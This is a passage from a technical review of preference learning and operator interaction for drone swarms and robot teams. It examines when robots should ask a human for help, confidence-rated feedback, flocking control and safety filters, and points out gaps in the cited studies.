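PLBA can still use the operator's value immediately, since a live answer replaces the prediction for that part of the route. At the next forest, however, the model again predicts almost 5, and the low variance makes PLBA less likely to ask the operator.

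Simulated volunteers could show how serious this problem is. In their tests of grouping, Kim and colleagues gave simulated users different preferences and added labelling errors separately, so they knew how much of the variation was disagreement and how much was error. This approach would also work for PLBA. Researchers could give simulated volunteers different preferred speeds, add a known amount of noise to their answers, and check whether the model recovers that amount.

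Of the two drone systems, Meta Preference Learning learns how people differ by treating each user as a separate task, while PLBA learns how places differ and how much the answers vary in each. A combined model could set its initial expectations from many earlier operators' answers, then estimate how noisy the current operator's answers are. It would need several answers from each person in similar places, because a single answer cannot show whether someone has unusual preferences or is just careless.

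### Letting people state their own uncertainty

PLBA infers noise from the situation. A more direct way is to ask people how sure they are. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) presents a method for this called uncertainty-unified preference learning (UUPL). Users compare two options and add one of four labels: very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain.

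UUPL uses a Gaussian process to learn a score, f, for each option. The probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f_A − f_B) / u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and u is a number that grows with the person's stated uncertainty. For a score difference of 1, the probability is 84% if u = 1 and 63% if u = 3. When someone hesitates between two options, the model therefore keeps their scores close together. By default, "confident" leads to about two thirds of the score difference that "very confident" does, "uncertain" to one third, and "very uncertain" to almost none.

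People use words like "confident" differently, so UUPL includes a calibration step. Participants see a made-up preference function for room temperature and pretend that it is their own. They then compare 50 pairs of temperatures and state their confidence each time. If someone says "confident" even when two temperatures have almost the same score, the software gives that word less weight when that person uses it.

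Stated confidence also affects the predictive variance. An option's variance falls as the user answers more questions about similar options, and confident answers reduce it more than hesitant ones. Peng and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated user who compared 19 °C with the other whole-degree temperatures between 10 and 26 °C. UUPL gave 19 °C the lowest variance, as expected, since it appeared in every comparison. One of the three earlier Gaussian process methods they tested gave zero variance to every temperature in the comparisons, even those that appeared only once.

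In simulation, they measured accuracy by the correlation between the learned scores and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Simulated task | Best earlier method | UUPL | Comparisons needed for 0.7: best earlier method | Comparisons needed for 0.7: UUPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 0.91 | 0.99 | 8 | 5 |
| Importance of objects on a table | 0.80 | 0.97 | about 30 | 5 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.73 | 0.88 | 62 | 32 |

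UUPL has an advantage here because it receives more information per answer. A choice with four levels of confidence has eight possible outcomes, or up to 3 bits, while a plain choice gives at most 1 bit. The simulated users also derived their confidence from the true difference in scores, so they were never overconfident. The results therefore show the value of accurate confidence ratings but leave open whether real people would give them.

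### What calibration changed for real users

Eight people tried UUPL with calibrated confidence, with uncalibrated confidence, and with confidence ignored. In the first test, they pretended to have a given preference function and made 20 comparisons per trial. The function learned with calibration was the most accurate and varied least between people. Participants rated the calibrated version 7.2 on average, compared with 5.5 for the version that ignored confidence and 5.0 for the uncalibrated version. The uncalibrated version learned a more accurate function than the one that ignored confidence, but participants did not rate it higher.

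Two tests each used a single physical robot. In one, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee over a table of objects that mattered more or less to the participant, such as a keyboard or headphones. Participants compared points on a photograph of the table, and the software planned a route that avoided the important areas. The arm also slowed where the predictive variance was high. Participants rated the calibrated version's movement at 7.5 and described its changes of speed as safer and more natural. They had no clear preference between the other two versions.

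In the other, a mobile robot fetched an apple. It could take a short route through plants, where it might get stuck, or a longer, safer one. Participants also compared different speeds and distances from a rack that the robot could knock over. These choices resemble the drone operator's trade-offs between progress and safety. After 20 comparisons, the average ratings were 5.3 without confidence, 6.5 with uncalibrated confidence and 7.5 with calibration.

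These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group. Calibration also only makes people's use of the word "confident" comparable, and doesn't make them better judges of what a robot can do. When the task involves a cluttered table, the participant is the authority on whether the headphones matter more than the keyboard. But an operator who is certain that a drone will fit through a gap can be wrong, as the confident novices in the CSIRO tunnel study were about their robot's route.

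Peng and colleagues also name three ways the method can fail. If someone always answers "very confident", the labels add no information and UUPL works like earlier methods. If someone uses the labels differently from one task to the next, the calibration no longer fits. If people change their minds during a trial, the model receives contradictory answers.

### How much damage a confident mistake can do

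*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar model to vibrations in a game controller. The vibrations had four adjustable settings, including intensity and rhythm, the same number as in the earthquake system. Thirteen people each made 40 comparisons and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study also reports the noise level for each rating, so we can calculate how much influence an answer has. The last column excludes a small amount of extra noise that the model adds to every answer.

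| Stated confidence | Noise level | Probability of choosing an option that scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unsure) | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 (very sure) | 0.01 | almost 100% |

An answer marked 1 is barely better than a coin toss, so the model learns little from it, while an answer marked 5 acts almost as a fixed rule. If someone is very sure but selects the wrong option by accident, fitting that mistake will distort the model's other scores. Slips are likely in live feedback, so keeping the noise for the highest confidence level well above zero would be wise.

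The model predicted people's choices well, and participants reported a low workload. But Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same throughout the session, and their model leaves out fatigue, careless answers and the situation in which someone feels the vibration. A drone operator's preferences depend heavily on the situation. The procedure is also slow for use in flight. Each vibration lasts 3 seconds, so playing both options once in all 40 comparisons takes 4 minutes, not counting the time to decide.

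PLBA could use stated confidence without any comparisons. After entering a preferred speed, an operator could press a second button for "roughly" or "exactly", and the software could use that to set the answer's noise variance. The two answers at the edge of the wood would then get different weights based on each operator's stated confidence rather than the drones' speed. This would also avoid treating a firm minority preference as noise. Participants in both confidence studies could take their time, so it is still unclear whether people can judge their own certainty while supervising five drones.

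### Evidence from real drones and robot teams

Both Kent State evaluations ran entirely in simulation, so evidence from hardware has to come from other projects. *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment* (Wang, 2025) showed that a real drone can keep adapting to human preferences as it follows a river. The method, SPAR-H, learns from preferences about the drone's actions in individual states. The study used one drone, so the feedback did not have to apply to a whole formation. Following a river is also a narrower task than searching a flooded town, where the right speed and height change from street to street.

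*Scaled Autonomy* (2019) did use several physical robots, but its model predicted something else: which robot the operator would choose to control. The robots were small ground vehicles that drove laps around a room while avoiding buckets. The operator steered one at a time with a keyboard, looking through its front camera. The experiment had three phases:

1. The software learned to drive from 2,000 examples of the operator's steering.
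2. The operator supervised two robots, and the software recorded 1,300 choices of which one to control.
3. The operator supervised three robots, either choosing freely or letting the learned model choose every five seconds.

The team performed better when the model chose, so a preference model learned with two robots was still useful with three. This matters for teams that gain or lose members during a mission. Unlike the Kent State studies, this study also measured the performance of the whole team. However, the only operator was one of the paper's authors, and 1,300 recorded choices are far more than the few instructions that Meta Preference Learning needs.

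## When the robots should ask the operator

Questions take up the operator's time, but without them the operator has to notice every wrong prediction. PLBA, the flood system, asks the operator whenever the predictive variance at a point on the planned path exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues reason that a high variance means the model generalises poorly to the current environment.

The rule compares "covariance" with one number, but the five settings have different units. Suppose the typical error is 1 metre per second for speed and 3 metres for height. The variances are then 1 and 9, so only the height error would exceed a threshold of 4 and trigger a question. Yet the speed error is larger relative to the ranges in the earthquake study, at a fifth of the range for speed compared with a tenth of the range for height. Rescaling the settings, or giving each its own threshold, would solve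 this.

Huang and colleagues leave a bigger gap by giving no value for the threshold and reporting no test of it. They don't say how many questions the system asked, and they don't compare the rule with asking always, never or at random. They say PLBA greatly reduces the robots' dependence on people, but their experiments measure only prediction errors.

### Uncertainty that a question can reduce

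A prediction can be uncertain because the model has few answers from similar places, or because the answers themselves vary. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, more data reduces uncertainty from lack of data (*epistemic* uncertainty) but not uncertainty from noise (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Both contribute to the variance of the operator's next answer:

variance of the next answer = variance of the estimated preference + noise variance

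Suppose the model starts with a variance of 4 for the preferred speed in a forest, and the noise variance there is also 4. After n answers from the same kind of forest, the variance of the estimated preference is 4 / (n + 1).

| Answers so far | Variance of the estimated preference | Variance of the next answer | Reduction from one more answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
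| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 0.0004 |

The variance of the next answer always stays above 4, so a system that compares it with a threshold of 3 will keep asking the operator in this kind of forest forever, even though the hundredth answer adds almost no information. If the system uses the variance of the estimated preference instead, one answer is enough. Huang and colleagues don't say which variance their rule uses. Their formula for the distribution of the settings includes the noise, but the software could still compare either variance with the threshold.

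Leaving out the noise creates another problem, because PLBA also treats disagreement between people as noise. In the forest, where 20 volunteers are split between 4 and 6 metres per second, the noise variance is 1 and the variance of the estimated preference is about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the robots would question every operator at every point if the rule included the noise, and nobody if it didn't.

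*JUCAL* notes that measuring more features of each case can reduce noise, even though it may increase the uncertainty from lack of data. Giving PLBA the operator's identity as an input would turn much of the disagreement into missing information about a particular person. The variance would then be high when a new operator took over, and a question or two could lower it.

The value of an operator's answer also depends on where the robots are when they ask. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the data someone can collect. One answer from a forest could resolve the team's uncertainty there even if a thousand answers from open water had revealed nothing about it. This is a good reason to ask questions live, since they then concern the places the team actually reaches.

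### Weighing the cost of a question

A threshold should depend on what a question costs and what a mistake costs. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work this out for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

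acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal at p = 0.59, so the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less reliable than that. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

PLBA uses a single threshold for all situations. The threshold should be lower in an alley than over a lake, because mistakes in an alley have worse consequences, and higher while the operator is busy examining a possible victim.

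The calculation works only if p reflects how often the robot is right. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models and found that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The models also asked about as often when the penalty for asking quadrupled. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they examined, refusals to give a diagnosis fell from 78–100% to 0–6% when the option "cannot be determined" moved from the end of the list to the beginning. PLBA calculates its variance from data, which is a better starting point, but someone would still have to test whether its predictions are worse where the variance is higher.

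Sometimes the robot can find the answer itself. When an object slipped from the arm's grip, a classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force measurements, but at most 55% of the time from camera images. A drone that is unsure whether it fits through a gap could measure the gap before interrupting the operator, but it cannot measure how much clearance the operator wants.

### When people would step in

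In the thesis *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, Zhao (2026) found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgments of when it needs help, and argues for calibrating robots' requests to people's preferences.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give two examples in which a simulated car's requests for help did not match its supervisor's judgment. When the vehicle ahead suddenly turned right, the supervisor thought the car needed help, but the car's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for asking. Later, a more proficient car asked for help on a curve that the supervisor trusted it to handle. With a fixed threshold, a robot can keep asking at the same places after it has mastered them.

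The AIM method learns a score that predicts when a person would intervene. A person first supervises some runs and takes over when necessary. The software then gives the person's actions a target score of −1, and gives the robot's actions +1 if they differ substantially from the person's. It also passes scores back to earlier moments so that the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. As the robot's actions become more like the person's, the scores fall and the robot asks less often.

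AIM improved both the burden of human takeovers and the speed of learning by 40% compared with Thrifty-DAgger, which relies on uncertainty. The tests used one simulated agent at a time, in driving and grid-world tasks. For a drone team, AIM's first phase would be demanding, because someone has to watch continuously and demonstrate the right actions. The score also reflects that person's blind spots. If the supervisor never notices drones flying too close to power lines, the software won't learn to request help when they do.

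### Learning when help is likely to work

Even a well-timed intervention may not help. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed how eight people corrected a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case. It therefore makes most sense for a robot to ask for help when it is unlikely to recover alone and the person is likely to get it moving.

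In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained an alert policy on this principle at CSIRO. They used data from 134 simulated missions in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues in which novices intervened earliest. They added artificial interventions that imitated novice and expert operators to make the behaviour in the data more varied.

The policy looks at a recent stretch of the robot's movement, its progress in exploring and maps of nearby obstacles. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. The decision itself comes from reinforcement learning on the recorded missions, with these rewards:

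- At each step, the policy gets +1 if the explored area grows and −1 if it doesn't.
- If an alert leads to an intervention and then to progress, the reward is 1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the gain in explored area. An intervention without progress earns −1.
- If nobody responds to an alert, the policy gets −1 when the robot makes progress anyway and +1 when it stays stuck.

A barely measurable gain after an intervention earns about 6 points, and a gain of 3 earns 10.5, close to the maximum of 11. The policy's reward therefore depends more on whether the help works than on how well it works. The reward also counts progress that the robot might have made alone. To check for this, the CSIRO group replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more when it had help.

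In simulation, the learned policy did better than a set of fixed rules and a simpler policy that asked for help whenever predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. With artificial novices, the robot explored 217 square metres with the learned policy, 205 with the simpler policy and 190 with the fixed rules.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with learned alerts. The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area didn't grow for 10 seconds. Participants could respond by placing a waypoint. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot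 all the time.

| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with fixed rules and raised 37% fewer alerts. Workload was significantly lower than with fixed rules or no alerts. Trust, recovery time, and participants' ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly. Participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy checking photographs. They also reported less workload with alerts than without them, even when many of the alerts were unnecessary. Although alerts interrupt operators, they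 remove the need to watch constantly.

This study is the best evidence here that a robot can learn when to ask, because it tested a physical robot with people who had a competing task. But the sample was small and mostly novices, and everyone did one kind of task in one environment. The group couldn't use the logs to compare different types of failure. The physical test also had no condition in which the robot asked because of high uncertainty, so it doesn't show that learned alerts are better than a rule like PLBA's.

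Applying the policy to operator preferences would require a reward that includes task quality and robot safety as well as explored area. Explored area measures task progress, but a team that flies too close to walls may explore quickly until it crashes. If the reward counted only explored area, asking whether the operator objects to flying that close would add little to it.

Operators may also ignore requests. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) presents MICoBot, a single robot that estimates how likely its partner is to help. In one session, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. Giving a drone operator a reason, such as "narrow street, few earlier answers", might similarly make a question easier to accept.

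### Several robots and one operator

PLBA predicts one set of motion settings for the whole formation, so one answer from the operator serves all five drones. Robots compete for the operator's attention when they work in different places or have different kinds of problems. The CSIRO group leaves this case to future work.

Average workload can make the problem look smaller than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one operator from tests with a single robot. In a task with a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would keep the operator busy about 31% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But suppose each robot needs help independently for 3.1% of the time. When one robot needs help, the probability that at least one of the other nine also does is

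1 − 0.969⁹ ≈ 25%

About a quarter of the time, a robot in trouble would have to compete with other robots for the operator's attention. Drones that enter the same forest together would compete more often, because they would run into trouble at the same time.

One response is to rank the requests. According to the review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), the Fleet-DAgger method directs the operator to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. However, it assumes that operators can switch between robots immediately and doesn't account for network delays. *HELP* reduces switching by splitting the work between two people. A predictive model can also flag robots that need a person to take over.

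However, a ranking that scores each robot separately can't always give the best order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove this for software agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the waiting questions, because answering one delays the others. Their method therefore calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 artificial cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

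They also found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits. A drone with three open streets left to search could ask about the alley at the end before it gets there. If it asks only when it reaches the alley, it has to hover until the operator answers or guess where to fly. PLBA plans its path in advance, so it could in principle look for high variance further along the route and ask early.

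Another option is to prevent the requests from coinciding. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Shared Autonomy Based on Scheduling and Demonstrations*, schedule two robot arms that sand separate pieces of material. An arm can't stop in the middle of a pass without affecting the result, and the operator can correct only one arm at a time. The method works as follows:

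1. An expert demonstrates the task several times. Where the demonstrations vary, the software assumes that a robot may need correction.
2. The software delays the second arm and adjusts the speed of the parts that need no correction, so that the two arms never reach uncertain parts together. It leaves enough time between these parts to absorb delays that the operator's corrections cause.
3. After each run, it updates the probability that each part will need correction. Parts that people rarely correct can then overlap with anything, which shortens the schedule.

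The third step requires many runs. Suppose a part may run unsupervised once the software calculates at least a 95% probability that the part needs correction in fewer than 10% of runs. If the software initially treats all correction rates as equally likely, reaching that threshold takes 28 runs without a correction.

In simulation, the arms at first worked almost entirely one after the other and later alternated their uncertain passes. Ten people then tried a prototype with the final schedule. They finished sooner and had more idle time than when the arms worked one at a time, with no significant loss in paint removed. The evaluation covered only one task and two robots, and Hagenow and colleagues call it preliminary.

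A flooded town has no such repetition, so a drone system would have to predict where it will need help in some other way, perhaps from the variance along its planned paths. If two groups of drones were about to enter uncertain streets at the same time, one could slow down over open water until the operator had dealt with the other. Unlike a sanding arm, a drone can usually wait, although hovering drains its battery.

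### Time to answer and time to rest

People need time to answer, and they may need a break afterwards. Ong and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Interactive Gradient Descent for Real-Time Multiobjective Optimization*, build both into the timing of a robot's questions. Their robot pursues several goals, and the person tells it which trade-off between them would be an improvement at its current position. The robot keeps using this answer as it moves, until it has travelled far enough for the answer to be out of date. In simplified form, it asks again when

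distance since the last question = σ × speed / r

where r is the fastest rate at which the person's answer could change as the robot moves, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At a steady speed, the time between questions is roughly σ / r. If r is 1/40 per second and σ is 0.5, the robot asks about every 20 seconds. That would leave room for 5 seconds to answer and 10 seconds to rest, although the exact conditions are stricter than this sketch. A larger σ means fewer questions, but the robot relies on old answers for longer.

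Ong and Cortés prove that the robot still reaches the person's preferred outcome, with a guaranteed minimum time between questions. The proof assumes that the preference stays the same, that the person always answers within a known time, and that the designer knows how fast the answers can change. They demonstrated the method on one simulated robot that had to get close to two objects. An operator whose preference drifts during the mission would violate the first assumption, and a street that suddenly narrows could change the answer faster than the designer expected.

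*Event-Triggered Interactive Gradient Descent* fixes the rest period in advance, but the right length depends on how busy the operator has been. In the model used by the earlier *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), operators react slowly when they are extremely busy or extremely idle, so the software adds rest time to keep their workload between these extremes. A drone system that rarely asks the operator anything could therefore get slow answers too.

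### Supervising the fleet as a whole

With dozens of robots, even well-timed questions about individual robots could overwhelm one person. In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator deals with missions and groups instead. The operator can ask the software to add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. The software forms the groups and divides up the work. A lead robot in each group passes instructions down and reports progress back, so the operator doesn't have to direct every robot.

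In the main simulation, 80 robots completed 32 tasks with 482 subtasks in about three minutes. The operator started most of the exchanges, but the system had to ask a question once, when two of the operator's requests conflicted. The operator had raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots to another, which left too few robots for the first. The system displayed the conflict and asked which request to follow, and the operator chose the higher priority.

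This question came from a contradiction between two instructions. A variance threshold could miss the contradiction, since the operator may have stated both instructions clearly and the model may have low uncertainty about each. A drone team could also ask the operator when instructions conflict. If an operator asks for 5 metres between drones and a side-by-side formation in a street 12 metres wide, the system can detect that the street is too narrow for both and ask which matters more.

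HECTOR doesn't learn preferences, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the operator's workload. They mention nine requests in the three-minute simulation, an average of one every 20 seconds. Although that is few for 80 robots, it is a fast pace for one person, especially over a rescue mission that lasts hours.

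## From predicted preference to coordinated motion

PLBA, the flood system, gets a value for each of the five motion settings by predicting the operator's preference or asking for it. The software then checks whether these values fit the place the team is about to enter and turns them into a velocity for each drone.

### Fitting the formation into the available space

At each point on the planned path, four steps follow the prediction and any correction by the operator. Huang and colleagues give them in this order:

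1. The software updates its map of the surroundings and searches for the largest obstacle-free region.
2. It fits the preferred formation into this region, adjusts the settings where necessary and calculates a loss.
3. It tries other formations and switches to one with a lower loss.
4. The drones fly with the settings that result.

The search in step 1 uses IRIS, a method explained in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* (2024). IRIS begins with an ellipsoid around a point known to be free. For each obstacle, it places a plane against the part nearest to the ellipsoid's centre, measuring distance relative to the ellipsoid's shape. Together, the planes enclose a flat-sided region. IRIS then finds the largest ellipsoid inside that region and repeats the process, so the region grows into the free space. The final region is large, but not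 always the largest possible.

The region is convex, so a straight line between any two points inside it stays inside. Drones can therefore change formation within it without hitting a mapped obstacle, although they still have to avoid each other. But a convex region cannot bend around a street corner, so it may cover little more than one of the two streets there, and the software treats the rest as unavailable.

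Suppose the operator wants five drones side by side, 3 metres apart and at least 2 metres from the walls, in a street 12 metres wide. Ignoring the size of the drones, the clearance leaves a strip 8 metres wide, but the line needs 12. The software could reduce the spacing to 2 metres, or it could arrange the drones one behind the other, which keeps both distances and changes only the formation. The choice depends on how heavily the loss penalises reduced spacing compared with a change of formation, and Huang and colleagues don't define the loss.

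The pseudocode also has a gap. It tries other formations only if the first attempt returns a loss, and it accepts an alternative only if that returns a loss too. If a missing loss means that a formation doesn't fit, the pseudocode tries no alternatives when the first formation doesn't fit. If it means a perfect fit, the pseudocode rejects alternatives that fit perfectly. The actual program may handle this correctly, but the paper doesn't report how often a formation failed to fit or what the drones did then.

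The available space can thus override the spacing the operator wants, even if the operator stated it a moment ago in answer to a question. The preference model should still learn from the 3 metres the operator asked for. If it learned from the 2 metres the drones flew, it would treat the limit set by the street's width as the operator's preference and might predict tight spacing in the next, wider street.

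### Adding up the velocities

In step 4, a method called flocking control turns the settings into motion. Each drone repeatedly calculates its own velocity from its surroundings. According to *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018), early models needed only three rules: move away from close neighbours, match the velocity of those at a medium distance, and move towards distant ones. Both Kent State systems build on the model Vásárhelyi and colleagues developed for real drones. In the flood system, a drone's velocity is the sum of seven terms, each with its own direction and size.

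| Term | Effect on the drone | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | moves it along the planned path | speed |
| Formation | moves it to its place in the formation | formation |
| Repulsion | pushes it away from neighbours that are too close | distance between drones |
| Attraction | pulls it back towards neighbours that are too far away | distance between drones |
| Obstacle clearance | pushes it away from obstacles | distance to obstacles |
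| Height | raises or lowers it | height |
| Alignment | matches its velocity to that of its neighbours | probably none |

Huang and colleagues say that one or more settings can shape each term, but they don't say which settings go with which terms. The entries for the goal, attraction and alignment terms are therefore inferences. The earthquake system uses the same sum without the formation term.

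The earthquake system calculates its terms like springs that act in only one direction. For repulsion between two drones, the rule is

push = gain × (preferred distance − actual distance)

and there is no push if the actual distance is larger than the preferred one. With a gain of 1 per second and a preferred distance of 3 metres, two drones that are 2 metres apart push each other away at 1 metre per second. At 3.5 metres they ignore each other.

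When this rule is applied to obstacles, the push begins at the preferred distance, so that distance isn't a guaranteed minimum. With the same gain and a preferred clearance of 2 metres, the push at the wall is 2 metres per second. If the other terms move the drone towards the wall at 3 metres per second, it will hit the wall. The planned path should normally prevent this, but lowering the clearance setting weakens the push as well as shortening its range, and a setting of 0 removes it.

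Speed and clearance also depend on each other. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a drone must brake at v² / (2d). From 3 metres per second, it can stop within 3 metres by braking at 1.5 m/s². From 8 metres per second, it would need 10.7 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity. Both speeds and the 3-metre clearance are within the ranges of the earthquake study, but only the slower speed leaves a comfortable margin at that clearance. Vásárhelyi and colleagues build braking into their alignment term, which limits the difference in velocity between two drones according to the distance they have left to brake.

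They also had to tune 11 parameters together. For each flying speed, they ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best parameter sets. Each search took 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights and between two and six days on a supercomputer. They then increased the repulsion for safety and flew 30 real drones outdoors at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second without collisions. An operator who gives live feedback can change the speed mid-flight, but neither Kent State paper explains how the remaining parameters adapt.

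The real drones also stayed much farther apart than the earthquake study requires. The closest pair was between about 5 and 15 metres apart, while the study lets drones fly 2 metres from each other and even closer to walls. Satellite positioning on the real drones was off by 2 to 3 metres. With that error, a drone that appears to have 2 metres of clearance could already be touching the wall, so a real version of the earthquake system would need better sensors or larger minimum distances.

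### Capping the speed

The seven terms can add up to a speed well above the one the operator wants. In the flood system, the software then shortens the velocity to the preferred speed and keeps its direction. Suppose the sum is (6, 3, 2) metres per second, for forward, sideways and upward motion. Its length is

√(6² + 3² + 2²) = √49 = 7

If the preferred speed is 3.5, the software halves all three numbers and the drone flies at (3, 1.5, 1).

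Scaling the whole sum also weakens the part that avoids obstacles. If the obstacle term contributed 2 of the 3 metres per second sideways, scaling reduces its contribution to 1. This does little harm when the drone's own flight creates the danger, because the drone also approaches the obstacle more slowly. It matters more when a gust pushes the drone towards a wall or another drone comes too close, because the cap on this drone does not slow the gust or the other drone.

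The software could keep the obstacle term at full strength and shrink only the others. In the example, the velocity would then be about (2.4, 2.4, 0.8). The drone would still fly at 3.5 metres per second but would move sideways, away from the obstacle, at 2.4 instead of 1.5. Another solution is to raise the cap, which in the flood system equals the preferred speed. Vásárhelyi and colleagues set theirs 2 metres per second above the normal flying speed, which leaves room for evasive movements.

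The formula that Huang and colleagues print for the earthquake system scales every velocity to the preferred speed instead of only capping it, so slow drones speed up. If the terms nearly cancel out and leave a velocity of (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), a preferred speed of 3.5 turns this into (3, 1.5, 1). A drone that should almost hover would fly at full speed in whatever direction remained. The flood system corrects this by scaling only velocities that are too fast.

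### Limits that feedback cannot change

Obstacle clearance is a learned preference in both systems, so mistaken feedback can weaken the protection against collisions. The search for free space doesn't catch the mistake. In the earthquake system, the software enlarges every obstacle by the preferred clearance before it searches. If a mistake lowers that clearance from 2 metres to 0.5, the free strip in a 12-metre street grows from 8 metres to 11. The software then approves a line of drones 10 metres wide, which would not have fit with the correct clearance.

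A fixed safety filter works independently of the preference model. It checks each velocity just before the drone carries it out and changes it only if it is unsafe. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If drones must stay at least 1 metre from walls, h can be the distance to the wall minus 1. The filter requires that

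rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α controls how late the drone may slow down. With α = 1 per second, a drone 4 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 3 metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre the drone may not approach at all. As long as the drone follows its commands exactly and knows where the wall is, it never gets closer than 1 metre.

Suppose the drone is 2 metres from the wall, and the flocking terms give it a velocity of 4 metres per second along the wall and 3 towards it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The filter should act after the speed cap, because the cap could otherwise slow the movement away from the wall that a drone needs when it is already too close.

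*CBF-RL* (2025), which presents a way to train humanoid robots with these filters, describes two drawbacks. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, which can take a lot of computing power. It also has to stay on while the robot is in use, because the robot may never learn the limit itself.

In *HI-GVF* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a human guides several robots while a filter enforces fixed minimum distances between the robots and from obstacles. The filter acts after the operator's wishes have been taken into account, so the operator cannot reduce these distances. However, the robots must already meet the minimums at the start, and the filter can cause a deadlock in which none can move. To free them, *HI-GVF* temporarily increases the operator's influence.

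A filter could also introduce errors into a system that learns from directional instructions. Suppose an operator wants half a metre of clearance and the filter enforces 1 metre. The operator keeps pressing "less" and the clearance stays at 1 metre, but each press still lowers the model's learned value. If the operator later wants 1.5 metres, the first few presses of "more" only undo this error. When the team reaches a fixed limit, the display should show it and the software should stop learning from presses of "less".

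Fixed rules can also apply to whole tasks. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write mission rules as logical formulas, and a language model may only propose plans that satisfy them. The system completed 96% of tasks in simulated missions, compared with 76% for the best alternative. In one 11-minute mission with 40 robots, the operator still performed 140 actions in the interface, about one every five seconds. These rules can ensure that robots extinguish a fire before they rescue someone beside it, but they don't prevent a drone from flying into a wall.

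### Learning how cautious the filter should be

A filter designed for the worst case may be too cautious to be useful. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) use human feedback to adjust the filter. They tested this with a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. With settings calculated for worst-case errors, the simulated robot was safe but made no progress towards its goal.

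The method adjusts α and three numbers that determine how much margin the filter leaves for inaccurate sensors and movements. The robot tries three combinations of these values at a time. A user then says which run they preferred and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". A Gaussian process estimates how much the user would like other combinations. The software avoids combinations that the user is predicted to call unsafe, using a cautious estimate half a standard deviation below the prediction.

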